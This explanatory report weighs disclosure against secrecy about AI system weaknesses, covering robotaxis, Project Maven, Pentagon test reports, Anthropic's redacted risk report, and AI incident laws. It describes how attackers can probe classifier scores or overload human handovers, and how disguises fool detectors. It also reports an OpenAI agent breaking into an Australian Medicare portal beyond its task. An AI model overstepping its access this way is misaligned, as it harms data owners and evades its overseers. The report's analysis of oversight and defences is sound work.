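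Operating limits are meant to cover some of these failures. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which a company says its vehicle can drive itself, such as particular areas, types of road and weather. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), which the California utilities commission has put online, describes and maps the company's limits for the state. The California DMV can tighten a company's limits under its April rules by restricting fleet size, location, speed and weather, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

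Publishing an ODD discloses some weaknesses indirectly, because readers can infer where the company doesn't trust its system. This is fairly safe for taxis, since passengers can plan around a limit on bad weather and pranksters can't cause bad weather. But if the recogniser's ODD said "not for use in snow", an enemy driver who read it would know to move when it snowed. An ODD also reveals little about failures within its limits. For example, the cones stopped taxis on ordinary streets where they had permission to drive.

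Overseers need to know what happened in crashes to check whether the published limits are good enough. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. They reported 927 in the 12 months before June 2026, according to the California State Assembly. But companies can claim that three parts of each report are confidential business information: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (the conditions the system is designed for), and the written description of the crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) supports continuing the reports but objects to redacting these parts, particularly the description.

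The three gaps make it hard for outsiders to learn from a crash, because they can't tell whether a later software version fixed the problem, whether the car was somewhere it shouldn't have been, or how the crash happened. NHTSA can still read the full report, so this is restricted disclosure, but the restriction is commercial. An adversary would gain almost nothing from knowing that a car was inside its ODD, and only slightly more from knowing the version number. A detailed description could show somebody how to cause a crash, which might justify removing a sentence or two but not the whole account.

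Companies' secrecy claims may also go unchallenged. In 2022 a California judge let Waymo keep parts of its regulatory records secret after an unidentified party had asked the state for them. According to Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022), a key factor seemed to be that this party never joined the case. The judge had Waymo's detailed statements about why it needed secrecy, but no arguments for release from anyone who wanted the records.

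### Making the signals less useful to attackers

An operator can report coarser scores, such as "high", "medium" and "low" instead of 0.83. Honest users lose little if they only need to know whether to check an answer. But coarser scores do nothing against an adversary who wants to cause handovers, because the handover itself shows that an attempt worked. A patient attacker can also make up for some of the missing detail with more attempts.

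Limiting repeated queries slows those attempts. If the attacker in the 20-change example can try only 20 pictures a day, they can still find the answer on the second day if the system gives precise scores. If it gives only yes-or-no answers, trying every combination would take about 144 years. The two defences are therefore much stronger together than either is alone. But an attacker with 100 accounts could finish in less than a year and a half, so the operator also has to watch for accounts that behave alike.

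A limit on handovers per account similarly helps against overloading. If each account could cause only five an hour, the adversary who sent 40 hostile inputs would need eight accounts. The operator could also put cases from long-standing customers at the front of the queue, though newcomers would then wait longer. Neither measure helps when protesters use cones to stall taxis, because they don't need accounts. A taxi company needs enough staff to handle a sudden rush of handovers and a way to move stalled cars quickly.

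The third defence is to give the detail only to people whose identity the operator has checked. Anthropic has begun to distinguish between users in this way, though so far mainly in what its models will do for them. Security professionals whose defensive work the Opus safeguards block can apply to a verification programme, and Anthropic says it considers "account trust signals" when it refines the safeguards on Opus 5. It could do the same with explanations, telling a verified hospital which part of a request had triggered the classifier but showing an anonymous user only the category. Attackers might steal or buy verified accounts, and a student or independent researcher might struggle to get one.

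Verification is easier for the recogniser because the army already knows its crews. They can see the exact score for every picture, while the enemy driver sees none. A low score warns the crew about snow without a published report that an enemy could read. But if the aircraft circles back whenever the recogniser is unsure, anyone watching from the ground can work out which disguises cause problems, so the crew would do better to check the doubtful pictures without changing course.

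## Military AI: Project Maven and US weapons testing

The US Army has had much the same problem as the invented recogniser that misses vehicles in snow. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, looks for possible targets in drone and satellite images. According to figures Bloomberg published in February 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for soldiers. In snow its rate fell below 30%. It also sometimes confused trucks with trees or ravines.

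These figures are too old to show how well Maven works today, but no newer accuracy figure appears to be public. In 2026 the military used the system in the war with Iran, on a much larger scale than before.

### What the 2024 figures measured

The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 because its drones were filming far more than its analysts could watch. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise in North Carolina in 2020. A program scanned satellite pictures, picked out an old tank and asked soldiers to confirm the choice. When they agreed, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The data company Palantir has since built the Maven Smart System, which shows such detections on one map alongside other intelligence, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

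The soldiers in that exercise belonged to the 18th Airborne Corps, which did much of the work to turn Maven into a targeting tool. Katrina Manson reported the figures for Bloomberg, and she told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the corps had given her an unclassified demonstration. So the numbers probably came from people who used the system and wanted it to succeed, rather than from a leak or an independent tester.

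The 84% figure was for analysts working with the corps, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. The Kyiv Independent's *NYT*, an article about Maven in Ukraine, adds that the comparison covered various types of imagery. Outsiders cannot tell how well the results would apply in battle without knowing how many images were used, how sharp they were and how the testers counted mistakes.

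A single percentage also doesn't show what kind of mistakes a system makes. In an invented example, some pictures contain 100 tanks and 10,000 other objects that look a little like tanks. If a system marks 60 of the tanks and wrongly marks 1% of the other objects, it has found 60% of the tanks, but only 37.5% of its 160 marks are right. A commander who fears a surprise attack mostly needs to know the first figure, while one who is about to fire needs to know the second.

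Maven's early record shows that a system can be useful even when most of its detections are wrong. In Somalia, more than half were wrong, according to Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book on the project. But during one raid, the system detected someone hiding in the bushes whom no human analyst had seen.

The snow figure may have been out of date when Bloomberg published it. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recalls that Maven's models weren't adapted to snow or tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The Americans gathered more satellite pictures, had technology companies retrain the models overnight, and began to find things. If the figure predates that work, readers in 2024 learned about a weakness that developers had already reduced. Otherwise, the retraining achieved less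 than Manson's account suggests.

### What an opposing army could do with each figure

| Published finding | Use to an opposing army | What overseers would lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Maven is right about 60% of the time | Very little, since it doesn't show when the system fails | Legislators might assume the system can work unchecked |
| Soldiers are right 84% of the time | Almost none | Nobody could compare the machine with the people it assists |
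| Maven falls below 30% in snow | Move vehicles when it snows | Operators might trust an empty picture of a snowy road |
| Maven confuses trucks with trees or ravines | Park near trees, as armies already do | Operators might fire at a ravine |

The snow figure is the only one that would change what a sensible enemy does. If a column of trucks passes under three satellites, and each has an independent 60% chance of leading Maven to spot it, all three miss the column about 6% of the time. In snow, when the detection rate is 30%, they all miss it about 34% of the time. Waiting for snow therefore makes an unseen journey more than five times as likely, although the drivers would still probably be spotted. Their chances would be better if the same snow caused the model to miss them on every pass.

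Keeping the overall comparison secret would have harmed legislators most, because they were deciding how much to spend on Maven and how closely people should supervise it. A gap of 24 percentage points is highly relevant to both decisions. The corps already knew the figures, but the military was using Maven at more than a hundred locations by then, according to Best of AI's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven*, and most of those users hadn't taken part in the corps's tests.

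The Pentagon could have warned those users privately, given the snow figure to the relevant committees, and told the public only that accuracy varied a good deal with the weather. Overseers would still have had most of the benefit, and an enemy would have had to work harder. Publishing the comparison with soldiers was therefore easier to justify than publishing the snow figure.

### What the Pentagon has disclosed since then

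Officials have shared figures on Maven's speed much more freely than figures on its accuracy. In 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which was responsible for Maven's image recognition, said that the delay between an object appearing and Maven detecting it had fallen by 80%, according to Defense One (2025). In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, the director said this improvement took one year and presented it as what could be said "at the unclassified level". On accuracy, NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* uses the phrase "high accuracy".

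Maven has spread quickly. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that the number later reached roughly 80,000, based on Palantir's claims about growth. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that the Maven Smart System become a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget.

The United States used Maven in its war with Iran. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Nobody outside the military knows how many of these targets Maven found. If Maven had contributed to all of them, each percentage point of error would mean about 130 mistaken targets.

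Published opinions of the military's AI systems conflict. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from the American think tank SCSP, calls computer vision "mature" and criticizes the military for adopting it too slowly. Former officials told O'Connor (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026) that the systems had largely performed as programmed. But Shabibi (*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, 2026) found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm to civilians. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without a current error rate. Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, and the number of strikes it supported in Iraq and Syria remains classified.

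Shabibi describes a strike during the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and severed the right arm of a third. The survivor said the three were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

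A better accuracy figure wouldn't have prevented this, because Maven correctly detected a vehicle but couldn't determine whether the people inside were a threat. The Pentagon could explain this limit publicly, since an enemy gains very little from learning that software that recognises cars can't identify who is in them.

### Who hears about a weakness

Operators often find a weakness before anybody reports it. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed. They told the developers, who improved the algorithm for different conditions. The corps and its contractors worked in 90-day cycles of development and testing, so soldiers could see at the next exercise whether a fix had worked.

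That is restricted disclosure at its best, but it required soldiers and programmers to be in the same room. Most of Maven's users will never meet a developer, so they need the limits in writing. NGA has begun to do this for image models. It has criteria for accuracy and reliability and a standard model card, a short document that describes a model and its performance. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reported that the agency had accredited two models, one of them from Maven. A crew could learn about a model's weakness in snow from a card that gave results for each kind of weather, without the weakness being made public.

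Commanders learn about weaknesses from exercises and sometimes discuss them openly. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, said in 2024 that the command had tried an AI recommendation engine in exercises and that people were often better at choosing weapons and deciding what to attack first (Bloomberg, *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*, 2024). Legislators could learn from this that people still had to make these decisions, without an enemy learning anything specific to exploit.

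Allies also need to know Maven's weaknesses, because some of them now use the same software. NATO bought its own version in 2025. The Maven Smart System can show each user only what their role or clearance allows, and it includes a tool that helps officials decide which intelligence to release to partners. The United States could therefore easily give an ally's operators a list of Maven's failure modes. Whether to do so is a policy decision, and officials may hesitate because sharing the list with more countries makes a leak more likely.

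Congress and the public have relied mainly on a separate body, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over weapons that failed, including rifles that jammed in Vietnam. The office oversees realistic tests of major weapons and reports its findings every year. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, William LaPlante, a former head of weapons buying at the Pentagon, explained why it helps that outsiders can read the report: "the press picks it up, Congress pays attention to it".

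### Public, controlled and classified reports

The test office issued its 2021 report in two editions, one for the public and one for only Congress and people inside the Pentagon. The restricted edition contained "controlled unclassified information", which is material that isn't secret enough to classify but that officials still want to protect. Raymond O'Toole, the office's acting head, said he wanted to give Congress details that "shouldn't wind up in our adversaries' hands", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs, raising transparency concerns* (2021).

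The public edition, released in January, lacked performance data on more than 20 weapons programmes, including the Navy's newest class of aircraft carrier (Breaking Defense, 2022). Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that the Pentagon would abuse the restriction to hide failures. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, then obtained and released the controlled edition. It showed that F-35 fighters were available for use only 61% of the time on average, according to Inside Defense. Its F-35 section contained little that would surprise people who followed the aircraft closely, according to another Breaking Defense article (2022).

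A year later the office went back to one public report. Its new director, Nickolas Guertin, still defended the two editions, which he said had let the office be "more transparent" with Congress and the Pentagon. In principle, a controlled edition can do this by including information that an author might leave out of a report adversaries will read. But the office had also left out of the public edition material of a kind it used to publish, and a second edition increases what overseers know only if the public edition isn't cut as a result.

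The single report shows how much testers can disclose without helping an enemy much. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges* (2023) summarises its finding that most soldiers who wore the Army's new combat goggles had at least one physical symptom, such as nausea or eyestrain, and that troops did better in simulated missions with their existing equipment. The report also found that the Air Force had begun using a Palantir data service without any operational testing. A legislator can act on both findings. An enemy might be able to exploit the goggles' poor performance in low light, but can't exploit the fact that the data service hasn't been tested.

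Some findings are too sensitive even for a controlled edition and belong in classified reports. If the annual report is classified or controlled, the law requires the director to also give Congress an unclassified version that can be shared without restriction, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026). POGO points to a second law that requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website.

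### The removal of the reports and the loss of testers

On 30 July 2026 the test office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* reported that the Pentagon explained the removal by saying adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". An official said the reports were now on a restricted network for authorised staff.

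The worry is reasonable because a language model can read 25 volumes in minutes and list every complaint about a particular radar, which used to take an analyst weeks. Two harmless facts can also become harmful together, for instance if one report states that a sensor works poorly in rain and another lists the ships that depend on it.

But the removal did little to reduce this risk. Any foreign intelligence service that wanted the old reports has had years to save them. Many of the files were still on the Pentagon's site in mid-August for anyone who knew the address, and POGO has put its collection online. The removal was most likely to cut off people who would only have looked in the obvious place, such as reporters and soldiers' families. The Pentagon's argument is stronger for future reports, but testers could address it by checking each new report against the earlier ones before publishing.

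In August, Terrill reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) that Warren and Representative Donald Norcross were demanding an explanation. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a think tank, went further, telling Responsible Statecraft that hiding the information was "proof positive" that the weapons are garbage. Hiding the reports doesn't prove this, because an official might hide reports on good weapons too, but it does make it harder for outsiders to tell good weapons from bad ones.

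Cuts to the office's staff may do more lasting damage. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation to remove "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", which the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. The office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. It also lost its contractors from the Institute for Defense Analyses, who managed its test data, and the remaining staff had trouble accessing that data for about two months.

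In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects of the changes. The number of programmes the test office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year. By January 2026 the office had regained some of its posts, bringing the total to 45, and most of its cyber team. GAO acknowledged that the changes had streamlined some processes, but it found staff overseeing more programmes than they could handle, including some in areas they didn't know. It warned that troops might receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

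The gap is widest in programmes that use a fast-track route to get new equipment to troops. Only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes were on the office's list in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), even though Congress had given the office $10.6 million to watch more of them.

Undocumented weaknesses are a problem for supporters of secrecy too. A classified report can warn a commander about a weakness only if somebody has found and recorded it. If the testers never try a recogniser in snow, the enemy may be the first to learn that it fails there. A government that publishes less depends more on its own testers, because outside experts can't catch what they miss. Cutting both the testers and the public reports is therefore hard to defend.

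### Skilled enemies and trusting operators

The case for secrecy is stronger in war than almost anywhere else. The adversary may be a state with satellites, engineers and similar software, so it can use a hint that would be useless to a criminal. It also needs to succeed only once, because if a recognition system misses a single missile launcher, people may die before anyone discovers the mistake.

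Repairs can also be slow. The corps's developers could improve a model within weeks because it ran on servers they could reach, but Manson describes much more trouble with recognition software for drones. Developers trained it to identify Chinese destroyers, and it sometimes succeeded, but the models arrived late and were difficult to fit onto different aircraft. If the Pentagon published a list of the ships the drones failed to recognise, the Chinese navy would know which ones to send. A 90-day deadline makes no sense for a weakness like that. Even Probasco, an outside researcher who had watched Maven's developers at work, thought it inappropriate to publish the details of a system in military use.

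Adversaries don't always need a published report to find a system's weaknesses. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a DARPA exercise with a system for detecting people. For six days, engineers improved the system while Marines walked around in front of it. Then they put it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and another dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight.

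If each Marine had an even chance of succeeding, all eight would succeed about once in 256 tries. (Some went in pairs, so the real chance would be a little higher.) The engineers had trained the system on people walking, and it didn't recognise people who moved or looked different. The Marines had an advantage over a real enemy because they had spent nearly a week watching the engineers work. Even without that advantage, an enemy might easily try a box or a branch, because soldiers have disguised themselves for centuries.

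For the same reason, keeping this weakness secret could harm the defenders more than it protected them. A sentry would probably notice someone giggling inside a box, but might not be looking if he believed that the machine detected everybody. Someone would need to tell him that it had only learned what walking people look like.

Moore, of Central Command, argued that operators can manage because a human checks every step and "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off". This is a fair answer to false alarms, since an analyst can look at the box around a supposed truck and see that it is a ravine. But it doesn't work for vehicles the system misses, because there is no box to check.

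Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of a convoy on a road before Maven scans it, and Maven detects none. An operator who believes that Maven detects 90% of convoys will conclude that the chance has fallen to about 2%. But if it is snowing and Maven detects only 30% of convoys in snow, the chance is about 15%. The operator has reasoned correctly but underestimated the chance by a factor of six, because nobody told them Maven's detection rate in snow.

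Time pressure makes this worse. Probasco reports that army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 decisions about targets in an hour, and that the corps's targeting cell had roughly 20 people. If one person handled each decision, that person would have 72 seconds to make it. One officer told Manson that agreeing with the algorithm felt like "Accept. Accept. Accept."

Classification can keep a warning from the people who need it, since the soldiers using a system may not have the clearance to read a classified test report. Commanders can instead give operators the precaution and keep the measurements secret. For example, they can order crews to have a person examine every picture taken in bad weather. An enemy who captures the order learns that bad weather is a problem, but not that snow is much worse than rain or that the system misses seven vehicles in ten. The drawback is that the crews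 don't learn this either, and people follow a rule more carefully when they know how much depends on it.

### When a state gains by revealing

Militaries sometimes reveal secret capabilities. *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), by Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, draws on the nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union to examine how states choose between hiding a capability and revealing it. Revealing it can frighten a rival into caution, but the rival may then develop a countermeasure, and the capability loses its value in a war.

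Green and Long argue that the decision turns on how easily the rival could respond and on whether the state has something else that does the same job. In simplified form, a state should reveal a capability if:

**political gain > chance of a countermeasure × military value lost**

Suppose, on an arbitrary scale, that revealing a way to find hidden launchers brings a political gain of 10 but gives the rival a 20% chance of defeating it. If the state has other ways to find launchers, it might lose only 30 when this one fails. The expected loss is then 6, so the state should reveal it. If this is the only way, it might lose 80. The expected loss is then 16, so the state should keep it secret.

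This helps to explain why the Pentagon talks about Maven's speed and says so little about its accuracy. A rival who hears that American forces can strike 1,000 targets in a day may think twice about starting a war, and can't do much to slow the software down. But if the rival learns that Maven is less accurate in snow, it can wait for snow. The policy makes military sense, but it gives legislators a flattering picture because only the strengths are public. Legislators need to ask for the error rates in private whenever officials advertise the speed.

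Green and Long were writing about strengths. Admitting a weakness rarely deters anyone, but it can sometimes be useful. If an army has radar that finds trucks in snow, it loses little when an enemy learns that its cameras can't. An army that has fixed a weakness can describe the problem and the repair, which reassures its own legislators and discourages an enemy from relying on that weakness. A government that openly reports some failures is also more believable when it claims that a system works.

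A state also has an interest in its rivals' military AI being safe. If another country's recognition system mistakes a fishing boat for a warship, the resulting fight may involve everyone nearby. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed that states share information on how they test military AI, along with civilian research on AI safety. They also suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies to avoid dangerous encounters at sea.

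Testing methods are much easier to share than results. One army could tell another that it tests every recognition system in snow, fog and darkness, and against people in disguise, without saying how any system performed. The other army might use the advice to build a better weapon, which is a real drawback, but it might also discover that its own system fires at the wrong things.

The United States took a more modest step in 2023 with a political declaration on the military use of AI, which dozens of countries have endorsed. The declaration calls on states to train the people who use these systems to understand their limits, so that they don't trust the systems too much. A country can't easily do that if it keeps those limits secret from its own operators. The declaration isn't legally binding, and it doesn't require states to tell each other about weaknesses.

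Partners that fight together need to share their AI systems' weaknesses as well as their methods. Central Command has announced a joint AI task force with the United Arab Emirates, according to the Washington Institute. If one partner's recogniser fails in sandstorms, it could mistake the other's troops for the enemy, so the other partner needs to know about that failure beforehand.

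## Safety reports and incident reports with parts withheld

AI developers decide how much the public may read about tests of their models, much as the Pentagon does with its weapons tests. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the chance that its models would contribute to a catastrophe, after redacting some of the text. Anyone can read the rest, including legislators and people looking for a way around the safeguards. Future AI models may also be trained on it, since developers train models on public text.

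### What Anthropic cut from its August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July, including an unreleased one it calls Model 2. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their makers didn't intend, as low. In February it rated this risk very low.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, the company publishes a safety report every three to six months. It may redact details such as its training methods and the organisations it works with. The policy lists four reasons for redacting, but doesn't limit the company to them: to obey the law or honour a contract, to protect intellectual property, to withhold information that people could use to cause harm, and to protect individuals' privacy.

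Only the reason about harm directly concerns adversaries. The reason about intellectual property mostly concerns rivals. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) withheld commercially sensitive text only if the public benefit of publishing it was too small to justify the loss. The current list of reasons has no such condition, although the policy asks outside reviewers to weigh the same benefit against the same loss.

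Anthropic's August report lists "redaction scope and transparency" among the changes to its policy since February. Under the new rules, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists. It also aims to give a brief reason for each one, though it warns that many of the reasons will be very general. Anthropic says its previous report already met this standard. The contents list of its February report has an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]", so readers can't tell what the appendix was about.

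Another change in July reduced the number of people who see the full text. Anthropic used to share it with all staff who had regular clearance. It now has to share it with at least 200 employees, while the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some facts may be important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share across a growing company. This is a sensible precaution against leaks, but it reduces the number of employees who can tell whether the public version leaves out too much, and the policy relies on them to object if it does.

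The August report discloses at least one embarrassing failure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and about 50,000 people had access. Anthropic used a model to search the chats, and staff then read the 62 high-risk transcripts that hadn't come from its own teams or from deliberate safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse.

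Anthropic admitted that before April an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its contractors' firms. In March, attackers could have used that information to decide where to apply. By August it was much less useful to them, and it gave other developers a reason to check their own contractors.

Readers of the February report had no warning of the gap, because Anthropic hadn't considered those platforms as a source of risk. No rule about redaction would have helped them, since Anthropic didn't yet know about the gap. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

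Anthropic redacted another incident completely. It had given a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, with instructions to check whether the draft report left out too much. According to the resulting review, which Anthropic published, the missing incident was among the most informative about the alignment of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic could have described it in abstract terms. Anthropic called the review's three criticisms, including this one, fair. It said the other two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it apparently did not say the same about the redaction.

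A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, and this one finished its review in 24 minutes. Still, the public now knows that the redaction hides something potentially important, which a blank space alone wouldn't have revealed.

### Outside readers of the full text

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when two conditions hold. The report must cover a model that can fully automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, and the redactions must be so extensive that the public couldn't meaningfully assess the report's conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model meets the first condition. Any of these can decide that a report meets the second: the company's chief executive, its board, the officer responsible for the policy, or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees outside the company's management. The trust can also demand a review at any time, but it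 hadn't done so when The Next Web covered the August report.

In a compulsory review, the reviewer receives everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or keep its legal rights. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, and to say whether they accept its stated reasons for the redactions and whether any redacted passage matters to a point on which they disagree with Anthropic. If a reviewer rejects a conclusion because of redacted text, readers learn that they shouldn't rely on the public argument, even though they can't see the text.

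METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of Anthropic's reports, on terms that have varied between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review. The reviewers disclosed this, and reported that Anthropic had removed nothing and that they hadn't changed any of their conclusions.

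METR had better terms two weeks later, when it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had given METR the private report and extensive non-public data, and could redact non-public information from the review. But METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether any of the review's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The confidentiality agreements for jailbreak bounties don't let researchers make comparable disclosures.

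A company that can silently veto the publication of reviews can mislead the public even if every published review is honest. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews, three of them are damning, and it vetoes those three. The public reads seven favourable reviews by competent people and cannot know about the other three. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this, but it is much harder to do when reviewers can announce that the company used its veto.

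Both of METR's reviews of Anthropic's claims about automated research show why outsiders need to see the evidence. In May, METR (2026) accepted the February report's conclusion on this subject but rejected the argument for it. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. In November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

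Knowing about a miscounted survey answer doesn't help an adversary, so this kind of evidence is safe to give to a reviewer and usually safe to publish. But reviewers depend on the developer for most of what they read. GovAI's analysis of the policy, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, calls the reports a welcome step towards transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

### What the laws let developers withhold

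Anthropic wrote these rules for itself and can change them, as it did in July, but it must also follow rules set by California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that large developers must publish a yearly account of how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, and must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to a summary by the law firm ZwillGen.

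California's act requires a developer that makes redactions to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. The developer must also keep the full text for five years. An investigator can therefore compare the two versions later, but the state doesn't automatically receive the full text. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's approach to redactions.

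Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories disclose more to the regulator than to the public. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each of the most capable models, and may redact these only where national security law requires it. They have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove from the summaries anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they don't have to explain each removal.

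A Californian can therefore learn that Anthropic removed an appendix for security reasons, but may have to take the company's word for it. In Europe, an official can read the original, but the public may not know that anything is missing from a summary. The two approaches would work better together, because the official could check the redactions and the labels would help the public decide which ones to ask about.

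Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, adds another kind of check. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028. If auditors can see the full documents, they can check whether a redacted passage contains what its label claims and whether the public conclusion still follows once the passage is restored. They wouldn't have to read every redaction to discourage abuse. If a fifth of a developer's redactions were unjustified, a random sample of ten would include at least one of them almost 90% of the time.

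How much the audits achieve will depend on what the auditors have to judge. Anthropic's policy already provides for an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. An auditor with the same task could confirm that Anthropic had given a reason for every redaction without checking whether the reasons were true. A yearly audit may also come too late to help anyone decide whether to use a model, since developers now release new ones every few months.

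### How quickly developers must report incidents

A safety report mostly covers harm that might happen, and its writers can take weeks to decide what to withhold. After an incident, the people affected may need to know much sooner.

California gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, as Goodwin (2025), another law firm, explains. New York will require a report within 72 hours. The EU code sets deadlines of two to 15 days for an initial report, depending on the harm, and allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

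A report to the California office includes a short, plain description of the incident and the reasons it qualifies. The office and the attorney general may share it with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The public won't see it, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will instead publish an annual summary that combines the incidents and leaves out the developers' names. New York law doesn't require the state to publish individual reports either.

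Keeping incident reports confidential is reasonable for the first few days, because a developer that reports within 72 hours may not know the cause yet and often won't have finished a repair. If the state published every report immediately, developers might also write them more guardedly. But confidentiality makes less sense a year later, when the developer has fixed the problem. A hospital choosing between two models can't do much with a statement that the industry had six incidents.

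The 72-hour limit is better for an incident that is still going on, if officials accept an incomplete first report. A 15-day limit gives the developer more time to investigate, but it also gives an attacker more time to act. Both limits run from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that rarely checks its records can meet the deadline and still report months after the incident began.

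### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI had an internal AI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files.

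Emails and text messages released by the Australian government show how slowly the news travelled. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed most of this timeline from them:

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
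| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials know | 92 |
| 24 September | The public learns of the breach | 97 |

OpenAI has a partial excuse for the first 54 days, because it found the incident while reviewing records of billions of test and training runs and may not have known about it before then. The next 29 days are harder to defend. OpenAI may have wanted to establish exactly what the agent had reached, but Services Australia could have started work with an incomplete account.

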